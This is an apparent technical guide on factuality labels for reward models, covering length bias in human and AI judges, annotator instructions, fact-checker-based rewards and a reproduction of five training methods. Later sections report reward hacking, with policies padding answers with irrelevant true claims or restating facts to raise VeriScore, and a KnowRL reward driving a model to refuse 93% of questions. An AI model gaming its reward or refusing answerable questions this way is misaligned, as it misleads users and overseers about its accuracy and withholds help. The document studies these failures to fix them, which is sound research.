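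*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) shows a similar split between detailed and overall judgments. Participants rated notes by a person and by an AI system on sentences that might be offensive to disabled people. They rated the two about equally sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI system's notes overall, while 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute this preference to style and structure, though they didn't vary either to test this.

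### What AI judges reward

An AI judge costs little and doesn't get tired, but it tends to pick the longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this happens because longer answers usually contain more information, not because the judge rewards length itself. They split the quality a judge perceives into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it by conditional entropy, a statistical measure that rises with new content but not with repetition.

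To test this, they had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts in different ways and used GPT-4 to compare each version with its ordinary answer. Holding information mass roughly constant, they asked for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of irrelevant detail, and all of these lost more often than they won. The ordinary answer repeated three times also lost more often than it won, although a judge that chose by word count alone would have preferred it. They then varied the information mass without restricting desirability. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones won 65.8%.

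The win rate doesn't keep rising with length. When Hu and colleagues asked for answers of set lengths, it rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913.

They didn't vary factual correctness by itself. Conditional entropy doesn't measure truth, so an invented anecdote adds information mass just as a real one does, and a judge that can't recognise the invention would presumably reward it. For factuality data, the finding therefore points to a bias towards apparent detail instead of length, and cutting padding from the answers won't remove it.

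People turned out to have much the same taste. Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work with language models to make the same comparisons, and then repeated everything with a reference answer from the same 200-word length band as the answer under test:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | AI judge, usual reference | People, similar length | AI judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
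| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People rejected the concise answers even more often than the judge did. Matching the answers' lengths moved every figure closer to 50%, so a good part of the preference for detail is related to length.

The two kinds of judge differ more over errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, took about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, along with the users' choices, and collected the preferences of 32 language models on the same pairs. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on 29 properties, such as politeness, rich information and the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. A logistic regression then estimated the chance that a judge prefers an answer that is better on one property and equal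 on all others. For errors, averaged over types of conversation, the results were:

| The preferred answer has fewer | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

A severe error counts against an answer at odds of about 1.7 to 1 when people judge and 3.2 to 1 when GPT-4-Turbo does. Users also disliked answers that admitted limits and liked those that supported their opinions. When they asked for advice, rich information and length were among the qualities they favored most. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues had ChatGPT take the role of their participants, it chose an admission of ignorance over a falsehood 70.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the people.

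This comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because it decided what counted as an error. The data leave out any falsehood it failed to recognise, including those that some of the users may have caught. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the errors it reported. Minor errors didn't affect either judge's judgments, and many factual errors that a developer wants a reward model to penalise, such as a date that is off by two years, would probably count as minor.

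Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems. Li and colleagues found that models of similar size had similar preferences whichever company had trained them, so a panel of them will tend to make the same mistakes. An AI judge may also favour whichever answer comes first or second. Any developer can deal with this as Li and colleagues did, by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

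Both studies used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so the percentages for current judges will differ. A better judge still needs to have learned the fact in training or be given the evidence.

### Asking about facts

Annotators asked which answer is more factual, instead of which is better, can still be influenced by their opinion of the whole answer. This happened in Hosking and colleagues' study, even though they told annotators to judge each kind of error separately. A narrower question works better. Annotators can mark one claim at a time, with the evidence beside it, while other people judge overall quality.

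Marking claims one by one should also reduce oversights. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), annotators looked for phrases in which a language model objects to a false statement. When two annotators disagreed, often one had missed the phrase and accepted it once it was pointed out. A factual error, such as a wrong date in the ninth paragraph, is at least as easy to overlook. Marking whole answers would have been slow and tiring, so annotators saw one line at a time, with the rest of the answer greyed out but readable. The same display would suit factual claims.

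Evidence given to annotators has to be short. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers compared short texts with the longer descriptions they were based on and highlighted errors. Experts who reviewed a sample found no error in slightly over half of the highlighted passages. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers marked facts as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in the source. Annotators therefore miss errors when they lack evidence and mark correct claims as wrong when they have too much of it to search. Long answers make both problems worse because they contain more claims to check.

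In the 2026 study *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three annotators read the question and the full answer, inspected candidate evidence and labelled each claim. They recorded the passage behind every judgment and, if the evidence refuted a claim, highlighted the wrong words. Two other people later relabelled 50 claims using those passages, and all the labels agreed on 94% of the claims. With only 50 claims, the true figure could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Because the relabellers were given the passages, the check covers how people read evidence but not whether they found the right evidence.

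How to combine labels deserves as much thought as what to ask annotators. Suppose four annotators each have a 30% chance of spotting a certain false claim. There is a 76% chance that at least one of them spots it, but only an 8% chance that three or more do. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the errors that somebody found. Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four answers, which may account for some of the errors their crowdworkers seemed to miss. In the fact-checking study, a verdict with evidence took precedence over "not enough information", no matter how many people chose the latter. That rule is sensible for errors if someone checks the evidence, which is necessary because people raise many false alarms.

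### Ratings, comparisons and ties

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found that annotators agreed with each other about as much when rating answers as when comparing them, although developers usually ask for comparisons because they expect people to be more consistent at them. In the study, 33 computer-science students judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data twice, once by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. The weighted kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons.

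In 12% of cases, a student's ratings favoured one answer, but the same student picked the other when choosing directly between them. Separate ratings have a practical advantage for factuality because they show when both answers are accurate or both are bad.

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, because annotators who all prefer long answers will agree with one another. Dropping the pairs on which students disagreed most raised the kappa for comparisons to 0.72, but removing disagreements raises kappa whether or not the remaining labels are accurate.

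About 20% of the direct comparisons produced no clear preference. If people have to choose anyway, they may decide by length or tone, so the form should offer a tie. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) counts a neutral response as half a vote for each side, which works when people find two options equally good. But if a developer also records "I can't tell which is more accurate" as a tie, the reward model learns to give equal scores to two answers that may differ greatly in accuracy. The developer should send those pairs to an expert or drop them from the dataset.

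### Checking the annotators

Annotators who pass an attention check have read the answer but may still be unable to judge it. Hosking and colleagues' annotators almost always noticed when an answer belonged to a different prompt, but they missed most factual errors. In *M4FC* (2025), people who had passed demanding attention tests still rejected correct labels, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of the task.

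A developer can test how well annotators spot factual errors by changing one claim in a verified answer and counting how often they find the planted error. The four versions of an answer in the crossed design suit this test, and adding a cautious and an assertive wording of each would cover tone as well. If annotators catch 60% of the errors in short cautious answers and 30% of the same errors in long assertive ones, the labels will favour length and confidence however carefully the pairs were balanced. With 100 planted errors in each type of answer, a gap that size is far larger than chance would produce.

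Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so experts should also check a random subsample of ordinary answers, without seeing the earlier labels or knowing which style each answer was meant to have. The subsample needs to include answers in which nobody reported an error, since these can contain errors that everyone missed.

A short instruction for the people who check facts might read:

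> You will see one highlighted claim from an answer, with a passage from a reliable source beside it. The rest of the answer is in grey for context. Does the passage support the claim, contradict it, or not settle it? If the claim could mean several things, choose "unclear". If the passage contradicts the claim, highlight the wrong words in the claim and the sentence in the passage that shows they are wrong. Please ignore how confident, polite, detailed or well written the answer is, because other people are judging that. Please also ignore whether the claim is relevant to the question.

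And for a separate group, who judge the answers as a whole:

> Which answer would be more useful to the person who asked this question? Consider how much detail they asked for. You may answer "equally useful" or "I can't tell". Please also say which facts you would want to check before relying on your choice.

Labellers can also be told how to account for length. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked them to imagine that each summary had a token budget equal to its own length, and to choose the summary that made better use of its budget. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. This instruction suits summaries, which are meant to fit a limited space. For ordinary questions, it would reward a dense answer that omits half of what the user needed.

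### Measuring the effect of length on labels

A developer can also estimate how far the finished labels follow length. The early example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues trained models that wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. To find out how much of their success was due to length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. In outline, it is

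P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(s_a − s_b + w · log(length of a / length of b)),

where s_a and s_b stand for the quality of the systems that wrote the two summaries and w for the pull of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves an estimate of how often a would win at the same length. The model trained on human feedback still beat the one trained only on examples, at every length they considered.

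Suppose system A wins 65% of comparisons with system B, its answers are always twice as long as B's, and we estimate w = 0.8 from other comparisons. A's log-odds of winning are 0.62, and length accounts for 0.8 × log 2 ≈ 0.55 of that. At equal length, A would win about 52% of the time, so nearly all of its lead came from length.

With planted errors, the same regression can use the known truth in place of system quality, and w then measures how much length sways the labellers when truth is held fixed. The adjustment changes the summary figure but leaves the individual labels as they were. It also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it removes credit for both.

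### When people want the longer answer

Someone asking how to treat a burn may well prefer a longer answer that also says when to see a doctor. Stiennon and colleagues make a similar point about summaries, where the better length depends on how much more the reader is willing to read for extra coverage. On this view, much of what researchers call length bias is what users want, and a reward model that has learned it is working as intended.

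People seem to like detail and tolerate the length it takes. Hosking and colleagues' raters liked longer answers until they became repetitive, and Hu and colleagues' participants preferred detailed answers even at similar lengths. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model lengthen answers without asking it to add anything new, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time.

A person who chooses the more detailed answer normally assumes the details are true. If three of the five extra claims are invented, the person has chosen the answer for information it didn't provide. A preference for length may be correct in a label for usefulness, but it is always a mistake in a label for factuality. Keeping the two labels separate lets the developer decide how much true detail should count and stops false detail from counting.

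A developer can adapt the design of Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues to measure how much of the preference for long answers is real. One group compares short and long answers, and another compares the same answers with every false claim marked, in a format that looks better than crossed-out grey text. If the second group likes the long answers as much as the first group does when the extra claims are true, but much less when they are false, then people wanted the detail and had assumed it was accurate.

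## Labels from automated fact-checking

Automated checkers such as FActScore and VeriScore judge claims one at a time, so a confident tone or a tidy list should affect their judgments less than a person's. For each answer, they return the number of claims T and the number of supported claims S. A developer can compute a score from these counts, rank several answers to the same prompt by it, and turn the ranking into preference pairs for a reward model or for DPO. The developer can also use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, but then the checker has to run on every answer the policy writes during training.

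In both cases the developer needs a formula that turns two counts into one number. People and AI judges tend to favour longer answers, but some formulas reverse this bias. Ranking by precision, for example, tends to favour shorter answers, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make few claims.

### Four ways to score the same claims

Precision is S/T. F1@K combines it with recall, or coverage. Nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography, so the metric treats a chosen number K of supported claims as full coverage:

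recall = min(1, S/K).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. K is usually the median number of claims in the answers of the models being compared.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a sum of three terms:

reward = S/(1 + T) + w · log(1 + S) + relevance.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail with weight w, and its logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. The third term adds a fixed bonus, 0.1 in the main model, if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

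Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and answer B makes 30, 24 of them supported. With natural logarithms and equal relevance, the scores are:

| Score | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 | B |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | A |
| Combined reward, w = 0 | 0.82 | 0.77 | A |
| Combined reward, w = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | B |

B has a higher combined reward than A when w · (log 25 − log 10) exceeds 9/11 − 24/31, which is when w is above about 0.048. Two developers with the same counts from the checker would therefore label this pair in opposite ways if one set w to 0.01 and the other set it to 0.1.

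The formulas also differ in how likely a new claim must be to be true before adding it to A raises the score on average. For precision, the claim must be more likely to be true than A's current precision, so a claim with an 85% chance of being true should be left out. While S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and a new claim raises it on average if the claim's chance of being true exceeds half the current score. That threshold is 30% for A, so F1@20 rewards guessing until the answer has 20 supported claims. After that, recall can't rise and only precision matters. For the combined reward with w = 0.1, A's threshold is about 73%.

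The counts don't measure whether a claim answers the question. If A gains ten claims that are true but irrelevant to the question, its precision rises to 19/20 = 0.95 and its F1@20 also rises to 0.95, so A now beats B on both metrics.

### Ranking by precision

Tian and colleagues built two versions of their method, FactTune. One scores a response by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The other needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and the response's score is the average over its claims. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will score highly.

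In biographies of people outside the training data, Llama 2 7B averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts after ordinary fine-tuning. It averaged 17.1 and 2.0 after DPO on the Wikipedia-based pairs, and 11.3 and 2.1 after DPO on the confidence-based pairs. So ranking by precision doesn't always make answers less informative.

Human evaluators confirmed the improvement for the older Llama 1 model. In their ratings, accuracy on medical questions rose from 66.2% before training to 83.8% after, a smaller gain than the rise from 53.4% to 80.6% measured by FActScore. The style also changed, and GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers as less conversational for 31 of 40 questions. Plain sentences may contain fewer doubtful claims, in which case style predicts the label even though FActScore doesn't measure it.

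Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, extended the approach from biographies to general instructions. They had a model pick out the instructions that call for facts, sampled four answers to each, and paired the answer with the highest precision with the one with the lowest. If the two differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale for following instructions, they dropped the pair. They mixed the remaining 3,315 pairs with 18,454 ordinary ones, ranked by how well the answers followed instructions, and trained Llama 2 70B with DPO:

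| Pairs used | Length, biographies | Supported / unsupported claims | Length, other factual prompts | Supported / unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,221 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 969 | 16.7 / 29.0 |
| Ordinary only | 1,494 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 1,586 | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| Factuality only | 1,166 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 1,192 | 17.5 / 19.0 |
| Both | 1,395 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 1,528 | 23.1 / 28.7 |

The paper doesn't state its unit of length, but the numbers are consistent with characters. Training on ordinary pairs made biographies longer and added more than twice as many unsupported claims as supported ones. Training on factuality pairs alone made biographies slightly shorter but other answers longer, so it favoured brevity only weakly here. It did reduce helpfulness, as the policy trained only on factuality pairs won 40.8% of comparisons with the policy trained on ordinary pairs, while the policy trained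 on both won 51.7%.

A pilot study in the same paper shows that training on correctly labelled pairs can still make a model produce more unsupported claims. Lin and colleagues paired open-book biographies, as the chosen answers, with closed-book ones from the same Llama 2 7B model. The open-book texts were more accurate, with 55.4% precision against 39.1%, but DPO on these pairs raised the number of unsupported claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. The researchers attribute this to the policy learning to write the kind of detail it had seen in the chosen answers without knowing the facts. When they ranked the model's own closed-book samples instead, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. The study trained policies directly on the pairs, but a separate reward model, which only scores text, could also push a policy towards detail it can't get right.

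### When saying less pays

The incentive to write short answers is strongest when a single error reduces the reward to zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave long answers a reward of 1 if a checker supported every claim and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims gets the reward 77% of the time and one with 20 claims 36% of the time. The researchers also subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little detail. Adding detail therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a flawless answer by less than 20 percentage points.

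The effect of training on the number of correct claims depended on how accurate the model already was. In the version that the researchers adopted, Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per biography to 8.0, while the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. These figures imply about 4.8 correct claims per biography before training and 6.1 after. On LongFact, a set of broader questions, 89.9% of the model's claims were correct before training. Training reduced the number of claims from 22.6 to 14.7, and the number of correct ones from about 20 to 14. The trained Qwen models also refused about 30% of the biography requests, and the researchers' strictest accuracy measure counts an answer without claims as correct.

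Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed K with a checklist for each question. To build each checklist, they sampled eight answers from the untrained model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and trivia. Recall is the share of the checklist that a new answer states correctly. To score truthfulness, they trained a small reward model on claims already marked as supported or refuted. This model scores new claims without a search.

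They trained Qwen2.5 14B with different mixtures of these rewards and tested it on long questions based on Wikipedia. They also used an AI judge to compare its answers on Factory, a set of difficult factual prompts, with those of the untrained model:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Wins on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
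| Half truth, half checklist | 55.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding truth alone nearly halved recall, and the judge rated the resulting answers very poorly. Adding the checklist restored recall and kept about two fifths of the gain in precision. The checklist contains only facts that the untrained model could already state, so an answer gets no recall credit for other relevant facts.

Rewarding precision doesn't always lower recall. When Li and colleagues used FActScore as the reward and started from the same untrained model, recall fell from 66.1% to 53.2% on the Wikipedia questions but rose from 61.4% to 63.4% on LongFact.

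### Adding detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their policy answered that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but nearly all of it was irrelevant to the question.

They first tried to keep DPO from simply learning to write short answers by training on pairs of similar length. From ten samples per prompt, they picked the pair with the largest difference in precision among those whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on 3,700 such pairs raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B from 45.0% to 67.8% on average over six benchmarks, and the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 25.7. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers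 to the untrained model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. Matching lengths had kept the answers from getting shorter, but the labels didn't reward usefulness.

They then used the combined reward directly, with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It needs a quick checker, so the researchers ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. They tried several weights:

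| Weight on detail (w) | Relevance bonus | Precision | Supported claims | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model, in the third row, was trained without an explicit reward for detail. Compared with the untrained model, its precision was 23.1 points higher and it made 23% more supported claims. Answers didn't shrink even in the first row, where only the precision term was active. The added 1 in the denominator may be one reason. An answer consisting of one true claim scores 1/2 and one consisting of ten true claims scores 10/11, so this version of precision penalises very short answers, which plain S/T doesn't.

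The trained model beat the untrained model with the relevance bonus and lost without it. The earlier example suggests why the size of the bonus matters. Adding ten irrelevant true claims to A raises the first term by 0.087, which is less than the 0.1 A would lose if the padding cost it the bonus. With w = 0.1, the padding gains 0.156, so it raises the total reward even if A loses the bonus. Padding always raises the reward of an answer that the judge would have rejected anyway, because that answer has no bonus to lose.

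These gains are large, but VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final factuality scores. Training used a faster version of it, and testing used the original. Chen and colleagues skipped human evaluation because of its cost, and they acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to the checker's quirks.

### Five methods on one model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, the method of Chen and colleagues (which they call FactGRPO), FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FactAlign learns from single answers and sentences that a checker has marked as good or bad. KnowRL and FAITH reward short answers that match a known answer and give some credit for declining to answer.

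They first tried to repeat each result in its original set-up, and none reproduced in full:

| Method | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 47.9% precision on biographies; 51.2% wins against ordinary training | 54.2%; 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points when retrained; up 2.7 for the released model |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on short questions from 1.9% to 4.6% | From 2.0% to 5.7% |
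| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies up 21.2 points, with more supported claims | Up 1.1 points, with fewer supported claims |
| FAITH | Precision up 1.2 points (without its retrieval stage) | Up 0.3 points |

KnowRL's result looks like a success because its accuracy measure leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10% for its starting model, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward encourages refusal because it gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds.

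Several of the failures have other possible explanations. The retrained FactAlign was trained without the general-purpose data used in the original, and the original paper also reports a small loss without it. FLAME's reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as the original.

They then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the untrained model on two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers. On the biographies, the results were:

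| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

No method gave a substantial gain on any of the four sets, and only two improvements were statistically significant. One was FAITH's precision on biographies after filtering for relevance, which it achieved by writing biographies that averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The other was FactGRPO's lead of 0.017 in the last column, which stopped being significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23, the median after they had added another model to the pool. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common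 misconceptions, FactGRPO's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% and FAITH's to 17.0%.

Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards, which they say favour length, format or brevity instead of factuality. As evidence, they scored every method's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward, adjusted for length, ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward favoured FactGRPO's answers only because all the others lacked the required format. For FAITH, the evidence suggests a different cause, because its biographies had already shrunk to three words during supervised fine-tuning on short answers, before reinforcement learning began.

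The researchers compared each finished policy with its supervised stage and found that the reward or preference step had changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. However, they trained only a small set of added weights, used less training than the original papers, and ran each method once. Their version of FLAME also started from text written by Llama 2 70B, although avoiding text from other models is central to that method. The study is therefore good evidence that these methods don't reliably work with limited training, but much weaker evidence about what their rewards would do in a full-scale run, where a policy has more time both to improve and to exploit them.

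The researchers asked the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had answered by the time of writing. They supplied missing training data and confirmed that one configuration had been lost.

### True claims that don't answer the question

Irrelevant true claims were common in the reproduction, appearing in between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies for every method except FAITH. In an early FactGRPO run without the relevance term, the policy wrote that it knew nothing about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. An answer to a request for Rangi Te Kanawa gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Adding the relevance term in a second run made no measurable difference, perhaps because the judge preferred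 the new answers only about a third of the time, so the term added an average of 0.03 to the reward.

VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims separately, such as two versions of the claim that someone was a community leader, and it counted bare song titles as claims. A policy could raise its score by restating one safe fact in several ways.

Amatya and colleagues describe the irrelevant claims as reward hacking because FactGRPO's reward rises with their number. A policy can clearly exploit the reward this way, but filtering for relevance removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. These averages don't show that the short training run taught the policy to add irrelevant claims.

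A relevance filter makes its own errors. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Among the claims they agreed on, the automatic filter was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the measured drop in precision is an upper bound. Precision also depends on how removed claims are counted. If the ten irrelevant claims in A are removed from both S and T, A's precision returns to 0.90, but if they stay in T, it falls to 9/20 = 0.45.

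### How the checker goes wrong

Two annotators also checked VeriScore's verdicts on the same 300 claims. They saw the search results but not the automatic labels, and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was inconclusive. They agreed with each other on 78% of claims, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of those. It was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it rarely accepts an unsupported claim but often rejects a supported one. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims by design, so 84% isn't VeriScore's accuracy on ordinary answers.

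If those rates held for every answer, a measured precision of P would correspond to a true one of

0.97 · P + 0.35 · (1 − P) = 0.35 + 0.62 · P.

A's precision would be 0.91 and B's 0.85, so the real gap would be 0.06 instead of 0.10. Evenly spread errors like these shrink the differences without reversing them on average. But wrong rejections are probably more common for obscure facts, which are harder to find in a search. In that case, a model trained on the labels would learn to avoid specific, little-known truths.

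The checker in FLAME seems to have been weaker. Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors it found and compared the order with human annotation. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.34, so if there were no ties, the checker put 67% of pairs in the human order. Training on only the best and worst of four answers should avoid many of the pairs that are close in factuality. Skipping sentences that a classifier judged to need no checking, such as "Of course", made the trained policy less factual, apparently because the classifier was unreliable.

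Changing the evidence had a larger effect than changing the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels depending on the source.

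The scores change even when the evidence stays the same. Two runs of the checker extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. F1@K depends on which models are in the comparison, because they determine K. For one set of biographies from the untrained model, it was 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. Amatya and colleagues also give answers without claims a precision of zero, which puts FAITH at 10.1% on general factual prompts. Leaving those answers out would raise it to 78.1%.

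### Choosing pairs from the counts

A developer can avoid some of these problems by leaving some pairs of answers unranked. If one answer has higher precision and at least as many supported, relevant claims, any sensible formula will rank it higher. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A has higher precision but B is more informative. Which is better depends on what the user asked for, so the pair belongs with the usefulness labels. It belongs in the factuality data only if the developer has decided how much to penalize a false claim.

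The developer should merge duplicate claims and remove irrelevant ones before counting, then run the checker twice and keep only the pairs ranked in the same order both times. Recording contradicted claims separately from claims for which the search found nothing also helps, because a label based on one contradicted date is much more reliable than one based on three facts that are merely hard to find.

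The surviving pairs still need the length count described earlier, done separately for each scoring formula. If the chosen answer is shorter in most pairs, the reward model may learn to reward brevity, and a length penalty would make that worse.

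## Correcting for length during training

A developer who can still generate answers should balance their lengths before training. Correcting the reward model is worth trying when the pairs already exist or when balancing would discard too many of them, such as 600 of the 1,000 in the invented dataset. A correction can also target the labellers' preference for long answers, which balancing does not remove.

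### Subtracting a length term

The simplest correction leaves the reward model unchanged and replaces its score with

corrected score = r(answer) − α · length.

Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty and based its weight, α, on the standard deviation of the scores. *ODIN* (2024) points out that choosing α to remove the correlation between score and length also requires knowing their covariance, which keeps changing as the policy's answers change. The paper therefore tunes α by hand.

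Another way to choose α is to fit a straight line to scores and lengths and use its slope. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for every supported claim, which its developer wants, and 0.002 for every word, which is the bias:

| Answer | Words | Supported claims | Score | Minus 0.007 per word | Minus 0.002 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 200 | 10 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
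| Long | 300 | 15 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Medium, padded | 300 | 10 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

A line through the scores of the first three answers rises by 0.007 per word. Subtracting 0.007 per word from each score removes the length bias of 0.002 per word, but also the 0.005 per word that the answers earned with true claims. An answer with fifteen true claims then scores no higher than one with five. The padded answer scores half a point lower than the unpadded answer with the same ten claims, although the two should score the same.

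The right penalty is 0.002 per word, because the padded answer has 100 more words than the medium one, makes the same claims, and scores 0.2 higher. The first three answers alone aren't enough to find this penalty, since their word counts and claim counts rise together. A developer who has counted claims can fit the score to both word count and the number of supported claims, then subtract only the part due to word count. This works only if the data include some answers in which length and the number of supported claims don't rise together.

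*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) replaces the straight line with a local regression, which estimates the typical score at each length from answers of similar length. The regression can follow a curve, but it still treats everything that changes with length as bias. Developers can also edit a finished reward model's internal representations, although *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports one case where this raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

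### Separate outputs for length and quality

*ODIN* moves the correction into training. The reward model gets two small output layers on top of the same language model, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, and the researchers add the term

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation across all answers in a training batch. The term is lowest, at −1, when the length output follows length perfectly and the quality output is uncorrelated with it. After training, the developer discards the length output and uses r_Q alone.

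The researchers trained policies with PPO and with a simpler algorithm, then compared AI judges' verdicts at each answer length. At a given length, policies trained on the quality output did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when training with the ordinary model included tuned length penalties and caps on the reward. These comparisons measure the judges' preferences, not the factual accuracy of the answers.

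The method assumes that good answers are not longer, on average, than bad ones. If true detail makes answers both better and longer, the quality output loses some of the reward for that detail, as in the table above.

Batches also mix prompts, so a model can remove the correlation between score and length across a batch while still favoring longer answers to each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, another has answers of 300 and 400 words, and in each case the longer answer scores 1 and the shorter one 0. Score and length are correlated across the four answers. If the model subtracts 0.5 from both scores for the second prompt, the correlation becomes zero, but the longer answer to each prompt still scores one point higher. The subtraction doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. Developers should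 therefore check for length bias within prompts, whatever the overall correlation is.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that length should count for some prompts and not for others. Their method, ALBM, keeps both outputs and adds a third that reads only the prompt and sets the weight on length:

score = r_Q(prompt, answer) + weight(prompt) · r_L(prompt, answer).

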